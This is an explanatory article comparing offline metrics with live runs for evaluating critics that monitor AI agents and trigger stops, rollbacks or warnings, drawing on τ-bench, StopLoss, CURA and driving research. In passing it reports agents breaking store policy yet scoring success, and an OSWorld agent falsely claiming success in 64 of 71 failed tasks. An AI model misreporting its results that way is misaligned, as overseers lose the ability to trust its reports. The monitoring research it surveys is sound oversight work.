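# Judging AI agent critics: offline scores versus complete runs under the deployed intervention policy

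## What a critic is, and the two ways to measure it

In research on AI agents, a critic is a model that scores how likely an agent's work is to succeed. The agent is usually a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. The critic is usually another language model that reads the record of those steps. Developers use critics to stop a failing run, warn the agent, undo an action or hand the task to a person.

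A developer can measure a critic by running it on recordings of runs in which it played no part and comparing its predictions with what happened. Or the developer can let the critic interrupt the agent during live runs and count how many tasks the agent finishes. These two methods can give conflicting results. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that scored very well on recordings, with an AUROC (a measure explained below) of 0.94, but lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points once it could interrupt.

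### Cancelling an order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents. The agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a written store policy, and reads or changes a shop's database through tools. Suppose the customer wants to cancel an order. The agent must first find the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. It must then check that the order is still pending, get the order number and a reason for cancelling, list the details of what it is about to do, and wait for an explicit yes before calling the tool `cancel_pending_order`. The store accepts two reasons, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake", and the policy in the later *τ²-Bench* (2025) explicitly rules out all others. Finding the same water bottle cheaper elsewhere, for example, is not an accepted reason.

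The full record of one such run is its trajectory: the task, each action, each observation that came back, and the final outcome. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, write the record up to step t as Hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where o₀ is the opening request, the a's are actions and the o's are observations. The critic turns that record into a score Sₜ. The finished run carries a label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. (Their scores are high when success looks likely. The examples below use failure scores, so high means trouble.)

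Y is a coarse measure. In τ-bench, it depends on whether the final database matches an annotated target and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break store policy by processing a return without asking for confirmation and still score 1. Some of the annotations are also wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a retail task whose official answer exchanges an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. A critic that flagged the unconfirmed return or the identical exchange would be marked wrong.

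A run-level critic gives one score to a finished trajectory. A step-level critic gives a score after each step, while there is still time to act. The two are also called outcome reward models and process reward models, as in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), which notes that single steps are hard to grade because an action that looks unproductive may be how the agent gathers information. A step score can also be ambiguous, since it might mean "this step was wrong" or "this run is heading for failure". An agent that opens the wrong order, notices, and opens the right one has made a mistake in a run that will succeed. Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic on 7,636 steps and gave every step the label of the run it came from, so the critic's score is a forecast about the run.

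### From a score to an intervention

A critic's score affects the agent only through the intervention policy, the rule that turns scores into action. The policy has four parts: a trigger, an action, a budget, and a choice of who continues afterwards. In Vasudev and colleagues' main set-up, the trigger is a predicted probability of failure above 0.6. In one version tested, the system then rolls back, meaning it undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent retry. In the other, it lets the action stand and appends a warning to the agent's context. The budget is three interventions in a run of at most 15 steps, and the same agent continues after each one.

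Other groups choose these parts differently, and the trigger doesn't have to use a score. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) have their critic comment on a coding agent's work on a fixed schedule, every five or ten steps. Polezhaev and colleagues mostly leave the timing to the agent, which can use a tool to request advice up to three times. Cuadron and colleagues intervene only before actions that change something outside the conversation, such as a cancellation, which make up 14–18% of steps. A helper model restates the pending tool call in plain words, the customer confirms or refuses, and the agent continues. Sadhuka and colleagues use an alarm to end the run.

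In the cancellation example, the same score from the same critic can be useful under one policy and worthless under another. Suppose the agent is about to cancel without having asked for a reason, and the critic estimates the chance of failure at 0.7, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.6. If the policy is to append a warning, the order will already have been cancelled when the warning arrives, and none of τ-bench's tools can reinstate it. A rollback works in a simulator, where software can restore the database. In a real shop that sends gift-card refunds immediately, as τ-bench's store does, the check would have to come before the call.

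### Scores on recorded runs

Offline metrics leave the policy out, or reduce it to a threshold. Take 100 recorded runs of the cancellation agent, 30 of them failures, and a critic that flags a run when its failure score passes 0.6. With made-up numbers, the confusion table might look like this:

| | Run failed | Run succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flagged the run | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Critic did not flag it | 6 | 63 | 69 |
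| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, 24/31 or 77%. Recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of failed runs that the critic flagged, 24/30 or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.79. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the critic flagged, 7/70 or 10%. F1 depends on how common failure is. A critic that flags every run gets an F1 of 0.46 on this set, but would get 0.95 on a set where 90% of runs failed.

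AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it, even though an alarm set at 0.6 would then never go off.

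A critic is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities of failure match the observed failure rates. For example, about 70% of the runs to which it gives a 70% chance of failure should fail. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one groups similar predictions into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's mean prediction and its observed failure rate, weighting each bin by its number of runs. The flagged and unflagged runs in the table above can serve as two crude bins. Suppose the critic's average score was 0.90 on the flagged runs and 0.20 on the rest. The observed failure rates were 0.77 and 0.09, so the ECE is 0.31 × 0.13 + 0.69 × 0.11, or about 0.12.

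Calibration can change how often a critic intervenes without changing its AUROC. Vasudev and colleagues corrected their critic's overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted constant. For the agent GLM-4.7, this reduced the ECE from 0.355 to 0.150 and the intervention rate by 71%. The AUROC for that agent stays the same because dividing by a constant cannot reorder its scores.

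### The value of a policy

Policy value takes the agent's behaviour into account. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines it as V(π) = E[Y(π)], where π is an intervention policy, Y(π) is the outcome a run would have if π governed it from start to finish, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness in the agent, the customer and the environment. The baseline policy, π₀, never intervenes, so the gain from using π is V(π) − V(π₀). The paper's running example is order cancellation, with a policy that reviews every cancellation the agent proposes and leaves all other tool calls alone. If the agent would finish 60 of 100 tasks without review and 66 with it, the gain is six percentage points, whatever the reviewer's precision or recall.

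The main difference is that an offline metric averages over states the agent reached without the critic, while policy value averages over states it reached with the critic intervening, and so depends on how the agent responds. Suppose a reviewer holds up the cancellation and has the agent ask the customer for a reason. The customer gives one that the store does not accept, and argues. The agent may then refuse, give in, or transfer the customer to a human, and the recordings may contain nothing like this conversation. The reviewer may next have to judge a tool call that the agent would otherwise never have proposed. Sawarni and colleagues therefore warn that adding up the effects of single interventions does not in general give the gain of a policy.

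Gandhi and colleagues saw small early differences between runs grow into divergent trajectories. To limit this noise, they made each run with a critic share its opening steps with the matching run without one.

The effect of an adviser can depend heavily on the setting. In an experiment by Polezhaev and colleagues on updated versions of the τ-bench domains, the agent Qwen3.8-27B could choose when to consult the large model Kimi K3. With this adviser, success rose from 50.3% to 59.7% on retail tasks but fell from 74.4% to 62.5% on airline tasks, under the same rules for consulting it. The airline set has only 20 tasks, with eight runs of each, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other airline tasks, but it is several times the standard error across repeats. Kimi K3 gave written advice rather than failure scores, so there is no AUROC to compare with these results. They still show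 that calling a critic good is incomplete without specifying the agent, the tasks and the policy.

### False alarms per step and per run

Offline figures also need a unit, such as per step or per run. Suppose a step-level critic raises a false alarm on 5% of the steps in runs that would succeed. If alarms at different steps are independent, the critic interrupts about 64% of these runs at least once when they have 20 steps (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 92% when they have 50. Keeping the share of interrupted 20-step runs to 5% would require a per-step false-alarm rate of about 0.26%.

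In practice, a critic's alarms within a run are correlated. The record at step 12 contains everything in the record at step 11, so a critic that reacts to something odd early on, such as a customer who writes in fragments, will tend to react to it again. Some runs also look worse than others throughout. Sadhuka and colleagues' method therefore doesn't assume that step scores are independent.

Correlation of this kind concentrates the same number of alarms in fewer runs. In the extreme case, the critic flags every step of 5% of successful runs and no steps of the others, so it interrupts only 5% of runs. In a less extreme case, it falsely flags 21% of the steps in one-fifth of successful runs and 1% of the steps in the rest. The average is still 5% per step, but the critic interrupts about 34% of runs. The 64% is best treated as an upper figure for alarms that cluster within runs. If the alarms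 were spread evenly, one to a run, the share of runs interrupted would be higher.

Recorded runs are enough to measure the false-alarm rate, because the critic does not affect a run until its first alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues define this rate as the probability that the score ever crosses the alarm threshold during a successful run. They found that calibrating the scores did not control it. Raw scores could also fail. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, a raw-score threshold meant to hold the rate to 40% flagged 60% of successful runs. To control the rate, they take the highest alarm value from each successful recorded run and set the threshold from the distribution of those maxima.

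After the first alarm, the recordings no longer reliably show what the agent would do, and the critic may itself cause later alarms. Vasudev and colleagues describe runs in which one rollback at the first step led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interventions until the budget ran out.

Researchers draw different conclusions about how to evaluate a critic. One view is that offline scores suffice for some uses, such as choosing among finished runs, where the critic doesn't affect a run in progress. Another is that only complete runs, with the critic and its intervention policy switched on, count as evidence about deployment. A third is that developers can estimate the effects of interventions from runs in which they intervened at random, or from copies of a saved state continued in different ways.

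## The case for judging a critic by its offline scores

Researchers who evaluate critics on recorded runs argue that offline tests use few resources, give the same answer when repeated, show where a critic goes wrong, and for some uses measure exactly what a developer wants to know. The two clearest of these uses are choosing among finished runs and stopping a run for good. In both cases, the critic sends nothing back to the agent, so the agent behaves as it did in the recordings. These researchers rarely claim that offline scores predict the effect of every intervention.

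### Cost, repeatability and diagnosis

Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which are critics that score a language model's answers so that developers can train the model on the scores or pick its best answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which require picking the one correct answer out of four. Running 160 reward models through the test took about 30 GPU-hours. Training a language model on the scores of a single reward model took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

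To test critics live, agent developers need new runs for every critic, threshold and warning wording, whereas offline they can reuse one set of recordings for all of these. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,523 runs of two coding agents and gave identical excerpts to all the critics they compared on a given agent, so no critic could look better because its runs happened to be easier. In a live comparison, random variation between runs can hide small differences between critics.

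Offline tests can also break a score down by type of mistake. In *Agent-RewardBench*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) had models choose the better of two responses in 1,136 agent situations, including web browsing, travel planning and household tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 61% across the three parts of the test but only 39% on the safety part, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the safety questions involve pop-ups designed to lure the agent into an unsafe click. An agent may make that click and still complete its task, so a critic's preference for the wrong click might never show up in a success rate.

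*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer breakdown. It grades a search agent's answer through a fixed series of questions: whether the answer cites a relevant document, whether several documents support it, whether those documents are independent, and so on. The grade is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. A developer can use such grades to find out, for example, that a critic spots missing citations well but mistakes three copies of one news story for three sources.

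### How well benchmark scores predict results in use

An offline test helps a developer choose a critic only if critics that do well on the test also do well in use. Malik and colleagues checked this for one such test, RewardBench 2, by using 113 reward models for post-hoc selection. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded the picks. The reward models' average results correlated strongly with their RewardBench 2 scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87 (1 means the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation).

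This figure depends on which language model writes the answers. The researchers also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the picks no longer separated good reward models from poor ones. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak model whose answers varied a lot in quality. A developer whose agent already succeeds on most tasks can expect a weaker connection.

They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, in which the language model is adjusted to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Four of the 17 cases show the pattern:

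| Reward model | Benchmark score | Result when picking the best of 16 | Result after PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the language model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same family and prompts, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Different starting model, highest score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Deliberately bad, lowest score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

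Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but almost useless for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this failure to its starting from a different model than the one being trained. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Among the nine well-matched reward models that scored about 50 or more, the benchmark score made little difference, and the models trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another.

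For the 14 reward models that were not deliberately bad, the correlation between benchmark score and selection result, calculated from their published results, is about 0.66. The correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.72, mostly because the five mismatched models had high benchmark scores. The researchers chose these models to cover different conditions, so the exact values would not carry over to another set. The change of sign is still informative, because the reward models and their benchmark scores are the same in both cases. In selection, a reward model ranks answers that the language model would have written anyway, whereas in training its scores change what the language model writes.

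Malik and colleagues recommend using benchmark scores as a guide for best-of-N selection. For PPO, they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own set-up instead of using the finished model. They found the same pattern with other reward-model benchmarks.

The experiment by Men and colleagues comes closer than training does to intervening in a running agent, because the critic influences where the agent goes next. They had GPT-4o work on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that require reading images, while a reward model guided a search. The method, A\* search, keeps a list of states the agent has reached, continues from the one with the highest score, and goes back to another when the scores drop. Across five reward models, success on these tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.981 with the benchmark score (p = 0.003).

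That is the best evidence here that offline scores can predict the effect of a live intervention, but it comes from only five models. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.73 to almost 1. The models also differ greatly in general ability, from GPT-4o to small open models, two of which scored about 50% on the benchmark, the same as guessing. A test of almost any skill might have put them in a similar order. Results from five such varied models can't show whether the benchmark can separate two strong critics, which a developer choosing between them would want to know.

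Results are much weaker where people want different things from the same answer. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of good answers to 2,830 questions. In each pair, one answer met a particular user's stated wishes and the other avoided them. They then used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model. They compared the reward models' benchmark rankings with their rankings in use by Spearman's correlation (Pearson's correlation applied to ranks), among other measures. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preference, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14. The new benchmark had higher correlations, 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training.

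Ma and colleagues overstate their result when they call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a language model. With six models, a Spearman correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Their confidence intervals for each model's accuracy are narrow because of the number of questions, but the small number of models limits how precisely they can estimate the correlation. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, InternLM2-1.8B, came second of six in both uses.

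The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a critic's accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not match its performance in selection, search or reinforcement learning. It recommends measures closer to the intended use, such as best-of-N scores for a critic that will pick answers. The choice between step-level and run-level critics also depends on the use. Step-level critics often do better at selection and search in multi-step reasoning, but run-level critics can do better in reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit errors in noisy step scores. Much of this advice supports offline testing, since a developer can compute a best-of-N score from recordings.

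### Better than other critics, or better than none

A correlation between critics' benchmark scores and an agent's success rates cannot show that any of the critics is worth using. Suppose five critics score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on a benchmark, and an agent solves 20%, 22%, 24%, 26% and 28% of its tasks with them. The correlation is 1, but if the agent solves 30% without a critic, all five make it worse, and the highest-scoring one does the least harm. The correlation leaves out the agent's result without a critic, and it would stay the same if every result with a critic fell by the same amount.

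In the study by Ma and colleagues, reward models helped more consistently in selection than in training. Without any reward model, their small language model averaged 0.136 across three subject areas. In selection, all six reward models beat the baseline, with averages from 0.179 to 0.226. After training with each of the six, the language model averaged between 0.077 and 0.333, and two of them left it with a lower score than it started with. The correlations alone don't show this difference between the two uses.

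Zhao and colleagues compared a search agent before and after training with a critic, a comparison that a correlation leaves out. The critic gave the exact grade on 83.9% of benchmark items, and its grades were the only reward for training the agent's answers. They fixed the question, the search and the retrieved documents, so the agent wrote only the final answer. On 512 such cases, an independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an average grade of 2.83 out of 7 before training and 4.19 after. This shows that training with a critic validated offline improved at least how the answers used their sources, though the grades don't measure whether the answers are true. Fixing the searches also removed much of the difficulty of a live run, because the agent stayed in recorded situations until the last step.

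When a critic is used to choose among finished runs, a developer can get the baseline from the same recordings. If the log holds several runs of each task, picking one at random for each task gives the success rate without the critic, and picking the one the critic scores highest gives the rate with it. The difference is the critic's gain for that agent on those tasks, so the developer doesn't need to infer the gain from a correlation.

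### What a recorded run can replay

Public benchmarks use other people's agents and tasks. A developer's own logs permit a stronger argument for offline evaluation, which rests on replay.

A critic can score a recorded run that the agent made without a critic, step by step, as it would have done live. K is the first step at which the intervention policy would have fired, or ∞ if it never would have. Before K, the critic would only have read the run's steps, so the recording is valid evidence about everything up to the first intervention, including when it would have come, how much the run had cost by then and what the agent had already changed.

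What follows depends on the action. If the policy ends the run for good, the agent does nothing more. A stopped run counts as a failure, and an unstopped run keeps its recorded outcome Y. The value of the stopping policy is then

V(stop) = E[Y · 1(K = ∞)],

where 1(K = ∞) equals 1 if the policy never fires and 0 if it does. The log contains everything on the right-hand side. The formula also shows that plain stopping can never raise the success rate, since it can only turn successes into failures. Its benefit has to come from saving money or time, or from preventing damage.

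Selection is simpler still, because the critic acts only after every run has finished and every outcome is in the log.

The argument fails if the agent, or someone else, continues the task after the intervention. If a rollback, a message or a handover to a person comes at step 12, the recorded steps 13 to 20 no longer apply. The developer then has to produce new steps, for example by copying the saved state and continuing from it both with and without the intervention.

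Even for stopping and selection, replay works only under certain conditions. The logs must come from the same agent, with the same tools and a similar mix of tasks, because a newer model makes different mistakes. The critic must not slow the agent enough to change the result, as it might if the run has a time limit. A stopped run can also leave work half done. If a customer asks the shop's agent to cancel two orders and the critic stops it after the first, the log shows the state of the database at that point, but the developer still has to decide how bad that outcome is. Selection also needs a sandbox or some other way to discard the losing runs, because in a real shop the first run to finish would already have cancelled the order.

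### Why a restart needs more than a stop

If a developer uses the same log to estimate the gain from restarting the agent instead of just stopping it, the estimate can be far off. In an invented example, an agent has made 1,000 runs on different tasks, and 400 succeeded. A stopping rule would have ended 280 of the 1,000 runs, 252 that failed and 28 that succeeded. By offline standards this is a good rule. It catches 42% of failures and interrupts 7% of successes, and 90% of the runs it stops would have failed.

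Suppose the agent restarts each of the 280 tasks from scratch. Since it succeeds on 40% of tasks overall, the developer might expect 112 successes from the restarts. Subtracting the 28 runs that would have succeeded if the rule hadn't interrupted them leaves an expected net gain of 84.

But tasks differ in difficulty, and the rule mostly stops the agent on hard ones. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds on 10% of the tasks the agent failed and on 80% of those it solved. The restarts then produce about 25 successes on the first group and 22 on the second, for a total of 47.6 and a net gain of about 20.

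| Policy | Successes in 1,000 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 400 | |
| Stop for good | 372 | −28 |
| Restart, 40% success on every task | 484 | +84 |
| Restart, 10% on failed tasks and 80% on solved tasks | about 420 | about +20 |

The critic's scores, threshold and confusion table are identical in the last three rows. The developer would not notice the problem from the agent's overall success rate either. If the agent attempted all 1,000 tasks again and succeeded at the rates in the last row, it would succeed on 380, close to the original 400.

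A developer cannot distinguish between the two restart rows using a log with one run per task. A log with several runs per task can help if the software restores the environment completely and the agent remembers nothing of its first attempt. A restart is then just another independent run of the same task, and the log already contains examples of those. If the agent keeps its notes, or sees a message explaining why it was stopped, the developer needs new runs.

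### Stopping coding agents early

Liang and colleagues apply the replay argument within its limits, because their system, StopLoss, can only end a run. For the critic, they fine-tuned small language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on finished runs of coding agents, labelling every excerpt of a failed run as a reason to abort. At step 5 and every third step after that, the critic scores the three most recent actions and their results. The run ends if the failure score reaches a fixed threshold.

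Like Sadhuka and colleagues, they set the threshold using the highest score in each successful calibration run. They allowed at most 5% of these runs to reach the threshold.

Their main measure, cost per retained solve, is the total spent on the agent and the critic, including the partial cost of stopped runs, divided by the number of successful runs that the critic did not stop. They compared StopLoss with larger general-purpose models acting as critics on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. AUC in the table is a version of AUROC that compares runs at similar levels of spending, because failed runs tend to be longer and more expensive.

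| Agent | Critic | AUC | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.561 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC of any critic in the study, yet using it made each solved task about a third more expensive. Its checks cost $127, against 44 cents for StopLoss. A developer who chose by AUC would have picked the wrong critic, but the cost figures come from the same recordings as the AUC scores. For plain stopping, developers therefore need a better offline metric, and live runs would add little.

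The savings on SWE-bench Verified are modest. With the GPT-5.6 Luna agent, the percentages work out to stopping about 6 of 119 failures and losing about 3 of 306 successes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, StopLoss never fired, and the developer would have paid for its checks for no benefit.

On SWE-bench Pro, where runs are more expensive, the savings are larger. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, cost per retained solve fell by 24.2%, but StopLoss kept only 72.2% of the successes, ending about 40 of 144 successful runs. Liang and colleagues had chosen the threshold to end no more than 5% of successful runs, based on 90 successful runs from a different collection of tasks. They state that the 5% is a target on the calibration data and isn't guaranteed when the tasks change.

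Cost per retained solve can also make such a result look better than it is. If c is the average cost per solved task without the critic, the developer pays 144c for 144 solves. With StopLoss, the developer pays about 79c for 104. That saves about 65c but loses 40 solves, so the policy is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about 1.6c. On SWE-bench Verified with the same agent, the limit is about 5.5c, so StopLoss is a better deal for most developers there, even though it saves a smaller percentage of the cost.

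### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

A developer who wants more than a target can ask for a statistical guarantee. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides one for an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. In 64 of the 71 failures it ended by claiming success, so its own reports were a poor warning of failure.

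Their critic doesn't call a language model. It tracks signs of trouble such as phrases like "going in circles", unusual step times and unexpected changes on the screen, and combines them into a score Sₜ at each step. A running total then accumulates the evidence:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5), starting from W₀ = 0.

If the step scores are 0.2, 1.5, 1.0, −0.8 and 2.0, the running total after each step is 0, 1.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.7. With a threshold of 1.6, the alarm goes off at the fifth step. Several odd steps in a row raise the total, but normal steps after a single odd one bring it back down.

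A procedure called Learn-then-Test sets the alarm threshold using successful runs set aside for calibration. It starts with a threshold so high that the alarm almost never goes off, and tests whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above a chosen limit, say 10%. If they do, the procedure lowers the threshold slightly and tests again. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. With 95% confidence over the choice of calibration runs, the share of successful runs that ever trigger an alarm is then within the limit.

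The test leaves a margin below the false-alarm budget. With 100 calibration runs and a 10% budget, a threshold passes only if it triggers alarms in four runs or fewer, because five or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the true rate were 10%. With fewer than 29 runs, no threshold can pass. In the experiment, the false-alarm rate at a 10% budget was 6.6%.

Kumar and colleagues also evaluate a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the run will look unlike successful ones. The odds are set so that the gambler cannot expect to make money on a successful run. The alarm goes off if the gambler's money grows tenfold. Ville's inequality, a theorem, limits the chance of this ever happening during a successful run to one in ten, however long the run lasts and however often anyone checks the total.

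When false alarms are under control, critics can be compared fairly by recall. The obvious alternative to CURA is to count the words and symbols (tokens) the agent has produced, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. On finished runs, AUROC was 0.828 for CURA's combined score and 0.802 for the token count, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.101). When judged by alarms during the run, CURA caught 41% of failures against the token count's 34% at a 10% budget, and 56% against 38% at a 20% budget. The token count is less useful during a run because a long run has produced no more text in its early steps than a short one. With 71 failures in total, CURA caught about five more than the token count at the 10% budget and about thirteen more at the 20% budget, so only the gap at 20% is large enough to be persuasive.

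The guarantee covers only false alarms. A critic that never fires meets any false-alarm budget but catches no failures, and StopLoss never fired with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The guarantee also depends on future successful runs resembling those used for calibration, and Kumar and colleagues say that recalibration is needed when the tasks or the agent change. Even with a low false-alarm rate, many alarms can be wrong. At the rates they report for the 10% budget, 361 tasks like theirs would produce about 30 alarms on failing runs and 19 on runs that would have succeeded. If the agent failed half as often, false alarms would outnumber correct ones.

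A guarantee about when alarms occur also doesn't establish what they achieve. Kumar and colleagues tested this by handing some tasks to a pipeline with a stronger planning model, Claude Opus 5. When they used the alarm to choose which tasks to hand over, the number fully solved rose from 290 to 305. A perfect choice of tasks would have given 313. They could not have obtained the 305 or the 313 by replaying the original runs, because those runs did not use the stronger planner.

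## The case for running complete tasks with the critic switched on

Some researchers accept only complete runs as evidence that a critic helps, because recordings cannot show what an agent does after an intervention. Self-driving researchers had a similar argument years earlier, because a car's steering determines what its cameras record next.

### The precedent in self-driving research

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. Offline, they measured how far each network's steering angles were from an expert's on recorded images. They then let the networks steer and counted how many of 25 trips the car completed. In a town that the networks had not seen in training, the correlation between steering error and success was only 0.39 in size. (The researchers left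 out the half of the results with the largest errors, which tends to lower a correlation.)

Two of the networks had similar steering errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second network made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which can end a trip but hardly changes an average over thousands of images.

Offline scores predicted driving performance better, with the correlation rising to 0.77, when the recordings included images from two extra cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off the expert's path, so the test also covered how well a network would steer back.

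*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 model variants on longer routes with more complex traffic. The two error measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69.

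Researchers now debate whether better offline scores can close the gap. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a model's plan for the next four seconds from a recorded moment and checks whether it would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, where models drive whole routes in a simulator. The Spearman correlation was 0.90, though across only eight models. The older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, had no significant relation to simulator results. SafeDrive had the third-best NAVSIM score but came fifth in the simulator, and the researchers think this was because its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. For models that process both images and language, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found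 weaker correlations of 0.42 to 0.66 between offline tests and driving.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) found a large gap between planning ordinary 90-degree turns and driving them. In NAVSIM, the plans of four models succeeded on 86–95% of turns. When the same models drove through turns themselves in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

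The models could plan a turn from the human driver's positions but not reliably from their own. One model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of recorded frames inside a junction, and in 12% once the model was driving. When the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees towards each model's weaker side at the entrance to a junction, three models failed 18–32% of the turns they had passed before. Correcting the heading of each plan, typically by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns on which the researchers tried it.

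Simulated driving tests also have problems. The WA-JEPA model passed 68% of turns in the HUGSIM simulator but only 9% in another. In HUGSIM, a replay of the human's own drive scores 0.88 without added traffic and 0.15 with it, because a replay can't react to that traffic.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines flaws in Bench2Drive's procedure but still considers driving in a simulator a more faithful test than comparison with recordings. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence and recommends combining a test on real recordings with one in which other traffic reacts.

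Offline scores have a further limitation for critics because they leave out the agent, which still has to respond to the warning or retry the action. The offline driving tests at least score the system that will drive.

### One critic, three agents

Vasudev and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 preprint. As the critic, they used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on recorded runs from HotpotQA and from GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and tools. They split the data by task, with 158 tasks for training, 19 for validation and 21 for testing, so the critic could not score well by recognising tasks from its training data.

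On the test steps, the critic had an AUROC of 0.936 and an F1 of 0.963. The AUROC was 0.982 for the agent Qwen-3-8B, 0.966 for GLM-4.7 and 0.897 for MiniMax-M2.1. These figures are less certain than they would be with 1,372 independent test steps, because the 1,372 steps come from only 21 tasks and all steps of a run share one label.

The researchers then ran each agent with and without the critic on 100 HotpotQA tasks, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that the critic had not seen in training. They tried both rollback and an appended warning, each with and without temperature scaling. The limits of three interventions and 15 steps applied to all four versions. They repeated most runs with three random seeds.

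The table gives the agent's success rate on its own and the range of percentage-point changes across the four versions. The changes are calculated from the rounded rates in the paper's main table.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Change with critic, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
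| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

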